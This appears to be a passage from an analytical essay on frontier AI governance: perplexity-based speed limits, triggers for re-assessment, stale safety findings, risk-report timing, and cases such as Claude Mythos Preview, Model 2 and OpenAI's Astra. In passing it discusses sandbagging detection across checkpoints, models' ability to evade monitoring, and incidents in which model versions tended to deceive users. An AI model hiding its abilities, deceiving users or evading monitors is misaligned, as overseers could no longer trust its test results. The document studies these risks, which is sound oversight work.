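### Objections to perplexity as the yardstick

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published the company's loss curve in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

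A limit on loss does not account for the capability that reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability score, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

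A developer could also easily evade the limit by changing how it trains so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. And a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also reports Anthropic's concern that companies could use the time gained to find better ways to train.

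The companies' figures are hard to compare in any case. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models each have a total loss of 100 on the same passage, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a log-perplexity of 1.0 and the one that splits it into 130 has 0.77. The second would reach a fixed perplexity limit sooner, although it predicts the text no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would correct for this, but the companies would still need to test on the same text and keep it out of all their training data.

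Capabilities could keep growing under a limit on perplexity. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models with published weights. Among models whose base versions had the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's general capability index still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, the limit would at most halve the pace of progress. Halving the pace would extend a sixfold safety margin from 4.9 months, at 81-fold growth a year, to 9.8 months. Ivanov is unsure that the result transfers, particularly once companies can improve their models only through post-training and more computation per task. Companies would then invest more in both, so the real slowdown could be smaller.

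Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would catch what loss misses, but the first two need a finished or nearly finished model and careful elicitation, so they would bring back the slow assessment that a limit on loss avoids. Pachocki had already mentioned "other measurements" besides perplexity, so the two companies disagree mainly about how much to rely on loss.

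### Slowing down without stopping

In September, before either proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He wants a lower growth rate all the time, not only during an assessment.

In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe AI is possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Someone who doubts that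 premise has much more reason to want a pause.

Amodei proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies with access similar to employees', speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that develops its successors without human direction), and a managed pace for the most advanced models. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. The essay also partly answers a criticism by Williams and Freund, who wrote that a company that blames a collective action problem for dropping its promise should press harder for regulation.

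Others object to who is proposing the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but asks whether the industry should regulate itself. Karpf also notes that when Amodei called for a slowdown, his company was winning the race. A limit that freezes the companies' current ranking would benefit the leader, which is a reason for someone other than the leading companies to set the limit and check the measurements, whatever Amodei's motives.

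A government could pause or limit training during the assessment. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. At 9-fold growth a year, effective compute would rise 27-fold in that time.

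## What starts a new assessment

A model keeps changing unless its developer stops all work on it, so the developer needs a rule for when it has changed enough to be tested again. The rule can depend on training compute, the time since the last assessment, scores on automated tests, a change in how people will use the model, or an official's judgement.

### Compute and time

A compute trigger starts an assessment once effective compute has risen by a set factor. Because a developer plans its training runs in advance, it can predict when the assessment will start and have testers ready. But the trigger misses improvements that take little compute. In distillation, for instance, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model can gain much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute.

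Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind no longer use a fixed factor to decide when to start a new assessment. Naver, a South Korean internet company, tests every three months or when performance rises sixfold, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that have to meet European rules, calls for a light test each time effective compute doubles. It also calls for further tests after each phase of post-training and before the developer gives the model new tools, opens it to new teams or uses it for major internal work. METR presents these triggers as an illustration, not a recommendation.

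An elapsed-time trigger starts a new assessment after a set period even if nobody has noticed an improvement, so it is a useful backstop. But when progress is fast, it allows more capability growth between assessments.

When Anthropic lengthened its assessment interval from three months to six in October 2024, one critic called the new schedule weaker and objected that even six months was not a firm limit. The Anthropic employee who had conceded the under-elicitation replied that the criticism contradicted itself, since the policy already required an assessment at least every six months. The reply suggests that Anthropic's staff read the rule as a firm limit, but it did not address the main complaint, that six months allow more capability growth than three.

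### Jumps on automated tests

A trigger based on test scores measures ability directly, so it can catch gains from fine-tuning or scaffolding that a compute trigger misses. It fails if the model already scores near the maximum or if the tests do not cover the ability that has improved. General benchmarks take few resources to run, but a model can become much better at one dangerous skill while its general score barely moves. The two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, differed mostly in their ability to write code that exploits known weaknesses.

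OpenAI's list of models that must take its automated tests for dangerous capabilities includes incremental updates and distilled models only if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Staff must therefore suspect a large gain before the tests that could confirm it become mandatory. Read literally, the phrase also excludes large gains that OpenAI expected. The framework's general rule may still cover them, because it applies to any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards do not address.

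If OpenAI has found a model to be below the High threshold, it also assumes that fine-tuned, distilled or compressed versions need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This spares the company many pointless tests, but it is risky when the original model was only just below the threshold.

A fixed schedule avoids the problem because the test takes place whether or not anyone suspects a jump in capability. Few companies have committed to one. When Stelling and colleagues scored the policies of twelve companies in December 2025, seven received 10% or less for how often they promise to test. Naver received 90%. Anthropic received 100% because it was the only company to specify both a time interval and a rise in compute as triggers for testing, but it replaced that policy two months later. The study measures whether a company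 states a commitment, not how good the commitment is, so Anthropic's score does not show that it tested often enough.

### Changes in deployment

A model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights. OpenAI gives three examples of changes that may require a new assessment: letting customers fine-tune a model, publishing its weights, and adding significant new features. Such a change requires one if it makes the existing report on the model's capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". For example, a report that relies on OpenAI watching for misuse stops applying once anyone can download the weights and run the model privately.

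The developer makes these changes itself, so it can test beforehand. It has much less warning of changes that others make, such as a customer's new scaffold or a cheaper method of removing a model's refusals. Most policies hardly address these outside changes. Stelling and colleagues examined twelve companies, and ten scored 10% or less for monitoring how risk changes outside the company, including changes in attackers' skills and the falling cost of elicitation. Microsoft partly addresses this by promising to re-evaluate its models at least every six months to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools.

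Access can also widen gradually. Google DeepMind may skip the full assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if the responsible internal body accepts the remaining risk. This is reasonable for twenty testers but not for twenty thousand, and the framework does not define "a small number."

### Judgement and the wording now in force

An official can order an assessment for reasons that no formula covers, such as a worrying report from a user. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides in unclear cases whether the framework covers a model. But officials can be slow to decide, and one who wants to release a model has a reason to judge its gains unimportant. Outsiders with the figures could check a claim that compute had risen fourfold, but they have no comparable way to check a claim that a gain was not "meaningful". All three companies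 now rely on words like this.

| Policy | What starts a new assessment or analysis | Compared with | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | A plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not address | The capability threshold | Before deployment |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance, if the gain could also undermine the case for accepting the risk | The last checkpoint given a full assessment | Before external deployment |
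| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A released model that is significantly more capable, or an internal model with significantly greater risks | All models whose risks it has publicly analysed | At release, or within 30 days of its determination for an internal model |

Google DeepMind has narrowed its trigger for a further assessment. In the previous version, from September 2025, it promised one whenever a later version of a model had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Version 3.1 also requires the company to believe that the gain could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The company therefore doesn't have to run a full assessment when a model only gets better at something like translation. But staff now have to judge how a gain affects the risk before they run the assessment designed to measure that risk. Google DeepMind may run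 lighter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities to help them, but it does not promise to.

Anthropic's rule requires a published analysis of how the new model changes the company's earlier conclusions. The analysis could rest on new tests, but the rule does not specify any. For models that Anthropic uses only internally, the rule covers two dangers, high-stakes misalignment and automated research. If an internal model were much better at designing biological weapons, that improvement would not require an analysis until the model's release, although someone could steal its weights before then. The 30 days run from the company's determination, not from the day it starts using the model. The dispute over Anthropic's AI research threshold showed that a determination can come months after outsiders think it is due.

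### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models, and they can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code covers severe risks in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the European Commission says is relevant only to a small number of companies. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15.

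The chapter sets out two stages of assessment, as the companies' own policies do. A company runs light tests at trigger points before and after the model's release. It can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computation per use, or the tools and other means available to the model. The company chooses the points but has to describe and justify them in its safety framework. METR's template leaves a blank for that justification. The light tests can be automated and need not meet the chapter's standards for full evaluations. If these tests, incidents or monitoring after release raise concerns, the company expands the assessment or carries out a full one.

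A full assessment is mandatory before a model goes on the market. The company must then repeat it if there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The chapter gives five examples:

- a condition that the company itself had listed as a reason to reconsider has come about;
- the model's abilities, tendencies or means have changed materially, for instance through post-training, new tools or more computation per use;
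- people use the model in materially different ways, or have built it into different products;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- new developments, such as much better test methods, suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

The last two examples can require an assessment of a model that has not changed. An accident with a competitor's similar model may be enough to require one.

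After any of these events, the company updates its Model Report, in which it explains its assessment to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the full assessment and the report before it offers the change on the market. Otherwise, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the event. The company therefore can't release a newly fine-tuned version until it has assessed it, but customers can go on using a powerful new scaffold while the company investigates. Once the company has approved an update to the report, it has five business days to share it with the AI Office. It can take up to 15 more if it supplies an interim report and the Office considers that it is acting in good faith.

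A company must also provide an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, based on a full assessment. It can skip this update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed. Each report must outline how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, which gives the AI Office some idea of the growth to expect before the next report.

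OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the May 2026 document on how the company meets such laws, is looser than the chapter in three places. OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether to update a report, whereas the chapter requires the update unless an exception applies. The chapter's first exception covers a model whose abilities have not changed, but OpenAI's version covers a model whose abilities have not "materially" changed. OpenAI also says it "may from time to time" run the light tests that the chapter requires. The framework gives two examples of trigger points. The release of an updated model is easy to recognise, but a reason to believe that the model's risk profile has materially changed again depends on someone noticing first. The document is a public summary, so OpenAI's full framework may follow the chapter more closely.

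### Small steps and the choice of baseline

Suppose a company has a fourfold compute trigger and releases six updates, each with 1.3 times the effective compute of the one before. After the fifth update, the total rise is 3.7-fold, and after the sixth it is

1.3⁶ ≈ 4.8

If the company compares each update with the previous release, it sees six 1.3-fold increases and never starts an assessment. If it compares each update with the last fully assessed model, the sixth update triggers an assessment. The company should make this comparison before it trains that update, because by the end of training the total increase will have passed fourfold. A sixfold margin would then have only a factor of 1.2 left, instead of the 1.5 that remains at exactly fourfold.

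Comparing a model with the previous release becomes less useful as a company releases updates more often. If effective compute grows 35-fold a year and the company releases an update every two weeks, each update raises effective compute by about 15%. After a year, the model has 35 times the effective compute, although no single update came near any plausible trigger for a new assessment. Small gains in test scores can also go unnoticed as they accumulate. A two-point gain may be too small to distinguish from chance, but six of them add up to twelve points, which the company will see only if it compares the current scores with those from the last full assessment.

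Google DeepMind avoids the problem by measuring change from the last checkpoint that had a full assessment. The European Commission's chapter does something similar by letting a company do less assessment work on a model that is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The reference model must itself have completed the full assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code appeared. A model that was only partly assessed has arguably not met this requirement, so a company could not use a chain of nearly identical models to move far from the original reference. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or to complete the work it skipped.

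Anthropic's baseline can move more easily. It includes every model whose risks the company has analysed in public, either in a full risk report or in the system card it publishes with a new model. If each system card includes such an analysis, the baseline rises with each release. This does no harm when the analysis is thorough, but a brief one may also count, so a series of modest gains could go without closer study. The full risk reports, due at least every six months, limit how long that could last.

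A developer can compare every version with the capability threshold itself, without using an earlier model as a baseline. OpenAI's general rule works this way, and so do the light tests that Google DeepMind may use to confirm that a version remains below a threshold. It then doesn't matter how many updates there are or how large each one is. However, the developer has to test for dangerous capabilities at every update, including many that turn out to be harmless.

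### Changes during an open assessment

Choosing a baseline is harder while an assessment is still under way. In the example with invented dates, the last completed assessment is from 1 March, and testers are examining the 1 May checkpoint when a newer version appears on 20 May. If growth is measured from 1 March, almost every new version will trigger a new assessment, because the 1 May version already did. Measuring from 1 May counts only new growth, but nobody knows yet whether the 1 May version is safe.

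None of the policies deals with this case directly, and their wording supports different baselines. Anthropic compares a model with those it has already publicly analysed, and the EU chapter accepts a reference model only if its assessment is complete, so both suggest using the older baseline. Google DeepMind refers to the last checkpoint "subject to" a full assessment, which could be a checkpoint that testers are still examining. A developer could use the older baseline to decide what safeguards the model needs for now and the newer one to decide whether to test again.

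It is also unclear whether a re-trigger restarts the assessment. Suppose a developer begins a 30-day assessment on day 10 of the 100-day pretraining run. Without restarts, the result arrives on day 40 and describes the day-10 checkpoint, but the model by then has four times that checkpoint's compute. If the developer restarts the assessment each time compute doubles, it restarts on days 20 and 40, and the first result arrives on day 70. That result describes the day-40 checkpoint, and the model by then has 1.75 times that checkpoint's compute. Restarting therefore delays the first result by 30 days, but the result describes a model closer in compute to the current one.

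The EU chapter suggests a compromise between the two, because it lets a company reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. Testers could finish assessing the first checkpoint, then repeat only the tests whose results are most likely to change on the newer version. If the first checkpoint is past the threshold, the newer version probably is too, and testers can move on to the next threshold. Otherwise, they still have to test the newer version.

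Repeating only some of the tests still takes time. According to the European Commission's chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, which is about as long as the confirmatory assessment in the example. A company that updates its model every two weeks cannot fit a new evaluation of that length between releases. It can combine several updates into one, reuse earlier results, or decide for itself that an update makes no material difference. The last option takes the least work.

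## When a confirmed result no longer describes the model

A company that judges an update immaterial keeps applying an older result to the newer model. This is safe only as long as the result still holds for that model, and later changes can make even a careful test's result outdated.

### What testers assessed and what the developer decides on

A result is stale when the thing a developer is deciding on differs from the thing its testers assessed by enough to change the answer. Age alone does not make a result stale. A year-old result can still hold for a model that nobody has retrained or connected to new tools, while last week's result may already be useless if the model has since had a round of reinforcement learning. A developer has to make five comparisons, shown here with invented details:

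| | What testers assessed | What the developer is deciding on |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The version of 1 May | The version of 5 June, after more training |
| Scaffolding | One agent with a command line | A customer's team of agents with search and shared memory |
| Elicitation effort | Three weeks of work by ten testers | Months of trial and error by thousands of users |
| Safeguards | Filters as they stood in May | Filters that staff have since loosened to spare harmless requests |
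| Users | Fifty partners the company has vetted | Anyone with a credit card |

Developers most easily overlook changes in scaffolding and elicitation, because these leave the weights, and usually the model's name, unchanged. In August 2026, less than six weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, Nvidia reported that a custom scaffold had raised the model's score on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, from 30% to 100% (Linford, 2026, *Nvidia's open harness moves the frontier to everyone*). Anyone can study the public tasks, so Nvidia could fit its scaffold to them, and the benchmark does not measure a dangerous ability. Still, anyone who had taken 30% as Opus 5's limit on those tasks would have had to discard that figure within weeks.

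A stale result was correct when the testers produced it, unlike a result that was wrong from the start. Testers can update a stale result by repeating the same test on the newest checkpoint, but if the original result was wrong because they used a poor prompt, repeating the test will only reproduce the error.

### Growth and findings of absence

Growth in a model's abilities can overturn a finding that a dangerous ability is absent, but not a finding that it is present. Suppose a capability threshold lies at 100 on some scale and testers place a model at 60. If the model's ability then doubles to 120, the finding that it was below the threshold no longer describes it. If the testers had placed it at 110, doubling would take it to 220, still above the threshold.

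A finding that a model lacks an ability therefore needs an expiry date. A finding that a model has an ability usually doesn't, because the developer can assume the same of more capable successors and use its testing time elsewhere. But a developer that finds a model has reached one threshold normally also finds that it hasn't reached the next, and that second finding can go out of date. Anthropic relied on both kinds of finding when it put Claude Fable 5.1 on sale with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. It could safely assume that the newer model still needed the safeguards, but whether they were still strong enough depended on its uncertain judgement that Fable 5.1 had not reached the next threshold.

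Findings that safeguards work become outdated just as findings that a model lacks a capability do, because calling a filter adequate means saying that attackers have no reliable way around it. Attackers keep looking for one, and the model behind the filter becomes more useful to them. In its May 2025 report on the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic acknowledged that their effectiveness might change and planned to keep checking whether the report's key points still held.

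The asymmetry does not extend to how a model tends to behave, because training can make a model more or less inclined to deceive its users. Anthropic saw several alarming incidents while testing Claude Mythos Preview, and the most severe all came from versions before the final one, according to *Section 4a* of an outside summary of the system card. A finding of bad behaviour can become outdated as easily as a finding of good behaviour, so testers have to check both again after each round of training.

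### When a finding of presence goes stale

The company may redefine the threshold. Until February 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the threshold with one about the overall pace of AI progress. If Anthropic had found that Opus 4.6 had crossed the old threshold, the finding would have remained true but would no longer have determined which safeguards the model needed.

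If a change of this kind makes the threshold harder to reach, a finding that a model did not reach the old threshold still holds. A model that cannot do the work of a junior researcher cannot replace the whole research staff either. Anthropic made a similar argument in its first risk report, also from February. If a company lowers a threshold, a finding that a model reached the old one still holds, but a model that fell short has to be assessed again.

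Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in May 2026, to track the danger better. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz reads the new wording as narrower, because it considers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts and leaves out other ways it might help. He also expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. A company needs some freedom to correct a badly set threshold, and if it could never relax one, it would have reason to set them all loosely. But a revision is much easier to trust if the company makes it before any model comes close to the threshold.

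A finding that a capability is present can also become less relevant as the alternatives improve. Some thresholds measure how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it, and this changes as other tools become available. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.3, an open model that came close to Claude Fable 5 in programming and agent work, on the day Anthropic published its August risk report. Fable 5 was as capable as the day before, but it now added less for someone who could download GLM-5.3.

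If every company compared its models with the latest alternatives, each could point to the others' models and none would ever cross a threshold. Anthropic avoids this for novel weapons by comparing its models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. Because this baseline is fixed, a finding that a capability is present still holds as competitors catch up. Anthropic may still argue elsewhere in a risk report that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, but it promises to acknowledge when it considers a model's risks significant in absolute terms.

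The model may also become weaker. A company may replace it with a smaller, cheaper one under the same name, or train a dangerous skill out of it. If a skill has been trained out, testers should check whether a little fine-tuning brings it back, since someone who stole the weights could try the same.

### Coverage dates and reporting periods

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, each risk report describes the company's models and actions as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. The report must cover every model publicly available on that date. It covers an internal model only if Anthropic has determined, by the time of publication, that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research could significantly exceed those in an earlier report. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this condition. Anthropic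 may add more recent information but does not guarantee that it is complete.

The 30-day limit improves on the company's first attempt, a pilot report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) stopped collecting evidence for that report on 20 August 2025 and finalised it on 26 October, more than two months later.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it must analyse significantly more capable releases. If it determines that an internal model is significantly riskier, it must analyse that model within 30 days.

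Without such an analysis, a reader could be relying on a picture about seven months old. Suppose Anthropic publishes a report on 1 August with a coverage date of 2 July, and publishes the next one on 1 February, the last day allowed. On 31 January, the newest report still describes the models of 2 July. If effective compute grows 9-fold a year, it rises in seven months by a factor of

9^(7/12) ≈ 3.6

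The table shows the same calculation for other ages and for the faster growth rates used earlier.

| Age of the picture | 9-fold a year | 35-fold a year | 81-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days (on publication, at the latest) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 4 months (if the next report comes after three months) | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 months (if it comes after six) | 3.6 | 8.0 | 13.0 |

Suppose a model was a factor of six below a threshold on the coverage date. After seven months, it would still be below the threshold at the slowest of these rates but past it at the other two. If reports came out every three months, the model would still be below the threshold at all three rates when the next one was published. Most of the delay comes from the time between reports, so publishing twice as often would shorten it much more than eliminating the 30 days.

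Someone who reads only the risk reports may have information that is up to seven months old. Anthropic also publishes a system card with each new model, and these are more recent.

### Mythos Preview and the February report

Claude Mythos Preview is an early example of how much can change between two reports. Anthropic made a first version available to its staff on 24 February 2026, according to *Section 1* of the same outside summary, and announced the model on 7 April. During those six weeks, the company's only risk report covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Mowshowitz considers the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview equal to several ordinary releases.

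*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, uses this case to illustrate how AI companies typically use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before release. Rules written for external release may miss the risks of that period.

The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic broke its own rule. Version 3.0, then in force, called on Anthropic to publish, within 30 days, a discussion of how certain internal models affected its last risk report. The 30 days, counted from 24 February, ended on 26 March, 12 days before the announcement. The post also argues that the discussion may have been due immediately, because Anthropic had given a small set of outside customers early access, which might count as public deployment.

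The ambiguity about when the 30-day publication period starts matters more than twelve days. Anthropic refined the rule for these analyses in May, in version 3.3. The period now starts when the company determines that a model is significantly riskier, so a company that takes six weeks to decide still has 30 days to publish.

Outside review lagged further behind. On 8 May, a month after the announcement of Mythos Preview, METR (2026) published its review of the February report's section on automated research. The review covered the risk from Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. It remained a valid judgement of those models, but by then Anthropic had a more capable model that the review did not cover.

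### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, the full 30 days after the report's coverage date of 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz remarks that a delay of that length would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. Claude Opus 5 came out after the coverage date, so the report did not have to cover it. If the following report comes out on the last permitted day, 14 February 2027, the August report will by then describe models as they were 214 days earlier.

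The report covered Anthropic's released models, the most capable of which was Claude Mythos 5, and two unreleased models called Model 1 and Model 2. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect to use it widely. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but the improvement was smaller than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

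By the time the public learned of Model 2, Anthropic's staff were already using it "heavily" for programming, agentic work and generating data. The report could therefore only explain the decision to begin internal use after it had been made. Version 3.4 requires such an explanation for the riskier internal models that Anthropic starts to use between reports. Public scrutiny can influence how the company uses the model from then on, but not what the model has already contributed to the company's code and data.

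Whether an older result would have been good enough for Model 2 depends on the measure. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general capability index, Model 2 was about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or roughly a month of progress by Mowshowitz's estimate. The difference was much larger on CoBench, where a model has to diagnose the causes of 449 research problems from inside Anthropic. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. With so many problems, chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. A company that relied on the general index might have concluded that its assessment of Mythos 5 also described Model 2, and missed most of the gain in the ability that matters for automated research.

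Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before staff used it widely. It first allowed limited use in parts of the company with better controls. The review was much shorter than one for a public release and consisted mostly of discussions among the people responsible. Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence in such reviews comes mostly or entirely from older checkpoints. Mythos Preview was the first model to get a review before internal use, and the company had allowed 24 hours for that review.

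With this order of events, some results will inevitably be out of date, because the best evidence about how a model behaves in daily work comes from letting people work with it. Limited use under close monitoring is a reasonable way to collect that evidence. Mowshowitz approves of the new review but thinks the main one should arguably come before widespread internal use, since that may be when the danger is greatest. Mowshowitz concedes that waiting for a full assessment of the final checkpoint would be expensive. Waiting may add little for a model much like its predecessor, but after a jump like the one to Mythos Preview, results from older checkpoints are a poor guide.

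Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October, 97 days after the coverage date. In that time, effective compute grows by a factor of about 1.8 if the annual growth is 9-fold, and 3.2 if it is 81-fold. The reviewers, who worked for METR, relied solely on the internal version of the August report. They had no evidence from which to correct for later changes, so the report's delay carried over to their review. Independent reviewers can find errors in a company's reasoning months later, but they need access to the current model to say whether the conclusion still holds.

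### Repeating cheap tests on the final checkpoint

A developer can often extend a result to a newer version without repeating the whole assessment. The simplest way is to run an inexpensive test on both the fully assessed version and the one it wants to release. The full result probably still holds if the first scores 62% and the second 63%, but it may not if the second scores 75%.

Anthropic combined tests in a similar way in May 2025, when it prepared the ASL-3 safeguards. It had people attack earlier versions of its classifiers on a large scale, which is slow and expensive. It then tested the pre-release classifiers with automated tests and a smaller round of attacks, which included its bug bounty programme (which pays outsiders for weaknesses they find). Its report separated the results for the earlier and later classifiers, so readers could see which evidence concerned the version closest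 to release.

The method depends on a quick test whose scores track the dangerous ability and can still rise. Anthropic had few such tests left for autonomous research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Opus 4.6 had reached the maximum on most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. A survey cannot be repeated overnight on a new checkpoint, because people first have to work with the new model.

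A developer can supplement an old finding with new outside evidence. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it kept the "low" rating for automated research from its August report. It supported the rating with METR's tests of the new model and its own judgement that the model was still well below Anthropic's human researchers.

### Testing several checkpoints

Testing several checkpoints shows how fast an ability is growing as well as its level. Suppose a model scores 20% on a test of dangerous skills, 30% after its effective compute has doubled and 40% after it has doubled again. One more doubling should bring it to about 50%. If the final version scores 50% after that doubling, the testers have some reason to trust the trend. If it scores 65%, the ability has grown faster than expected, and they should not apply the earlier finding to the final version.

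Comparing several checkpoints can also reveal a model that hides its ability. A model that had learned to hold back might score much worse than an earlier checkpoint, and testers would miss the drop if they saw only the final version. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 1,000 randomly chosen test transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a version without the usual refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the transcripts, and researchers read the suspicious ones. They found no explicit sandbagging. They also examined cases in which a later checkpoint had scored much worse than an earlier one, and found innocent explanations.

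The checkpoints have to cover the last important stage of training. Three checkpoints from pretraining show how pretraining raises a score, but they show little about the effect of the reinforcement learning that follows.

### Forecasts and stated tolerances

Testers can also attach a forecast to their result. They might report that the 1 May checkpoint is at one tenth of the threshold in effective compute and that they expect the model to reach between one seventh and one fifth by 1 August. The executives then have an estimate of where the model will be when they act. At the next assessment, the testers can measure the forecast's error and use it to set a better margin. In April 2026 Anthropic included sections on extrapolating to future models and on observations that could change its assessment in its separate risk report on Mythos Preview.

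A list of such observations is most useful if it states in advance how much growth the result can tolerate:

tolerated growth = threshold ÷ (assessed level × possible underestimate)

If a model measures at one tenth of the threshold and testers may have underestimated it by a factor of two, the result holds until the model's capability has grown fivefold. Counted from the date of the checkpoint, that takes 8.8 months at 9-fold growth a year, 5.4 months at 35-fold and 4.4 months at 81-fold. If the model measures at half the threshold, the same possible error leaves no room for growth, and the developer cannot apply the result to any later version.

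Tying a result's expiry to capability growth is safer than tying it to a date, because the result then expires sooner if the company trains faster than planned. However, setting the growth limit requires a numerical estimate of the model's distance from the threshold, which testers often cannot make with confidence. In that case, they can set a short expiry date and list the changes that would invalidate the result earlier, such as reinforcement learning in the dangerous subject, a wider group of users or access to new tools.

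In the example with invented dates, suppose the testers find that their result for the 1 May checkpoint holds for up to five times that checkpoint's effective compute. By 5 June the model has 1.4 times that amount, its scores on the quick tests have barely moved, and nobody has given it new tools. The executives can therefore apply the result to the current version. If the limit had been 1.3 times, the model would have passed it, and the executives would need a new assessment or stronger safeguards before going ahead.

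## OpenAI's Astra model between first warning and confirmation

The dates in the example are invented, but OpenAI has published enough about its Astra model to reconstruct most of a real interval. On the night of 6 August 2026, the company concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached the threshold, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. The release came 28 days after the warning, half as long as the interval in the example.

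| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI concluded or announced | Training, testing and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 August | It cannot rule out Critical capability | Astra work that falls short of new security rules pauses; other work, including testing, continues |
| 18 August | Astra may be Critical, and the framework will change | Largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold; smaller runs continue; many Astra tasks still paused |
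| 28 August | No announcement that day | A large reinforcement learning run restarts |
| 1 September | Astra meets the threshold, and its safeguards are good enough for release | Some small experimental runs still on hold |
| 3 September | Release of GPT-6 Astra | Customers can use the model, but few get its most advanced cybersecurity functions |

### The warning of 7 August

In its first announcement, OpenAI cited evaluations from the previous few days and expert judgement, but gave no scores. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. It had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, the lower threshold, in February. About six months later, it said Astra might have crossed the upper threshold.

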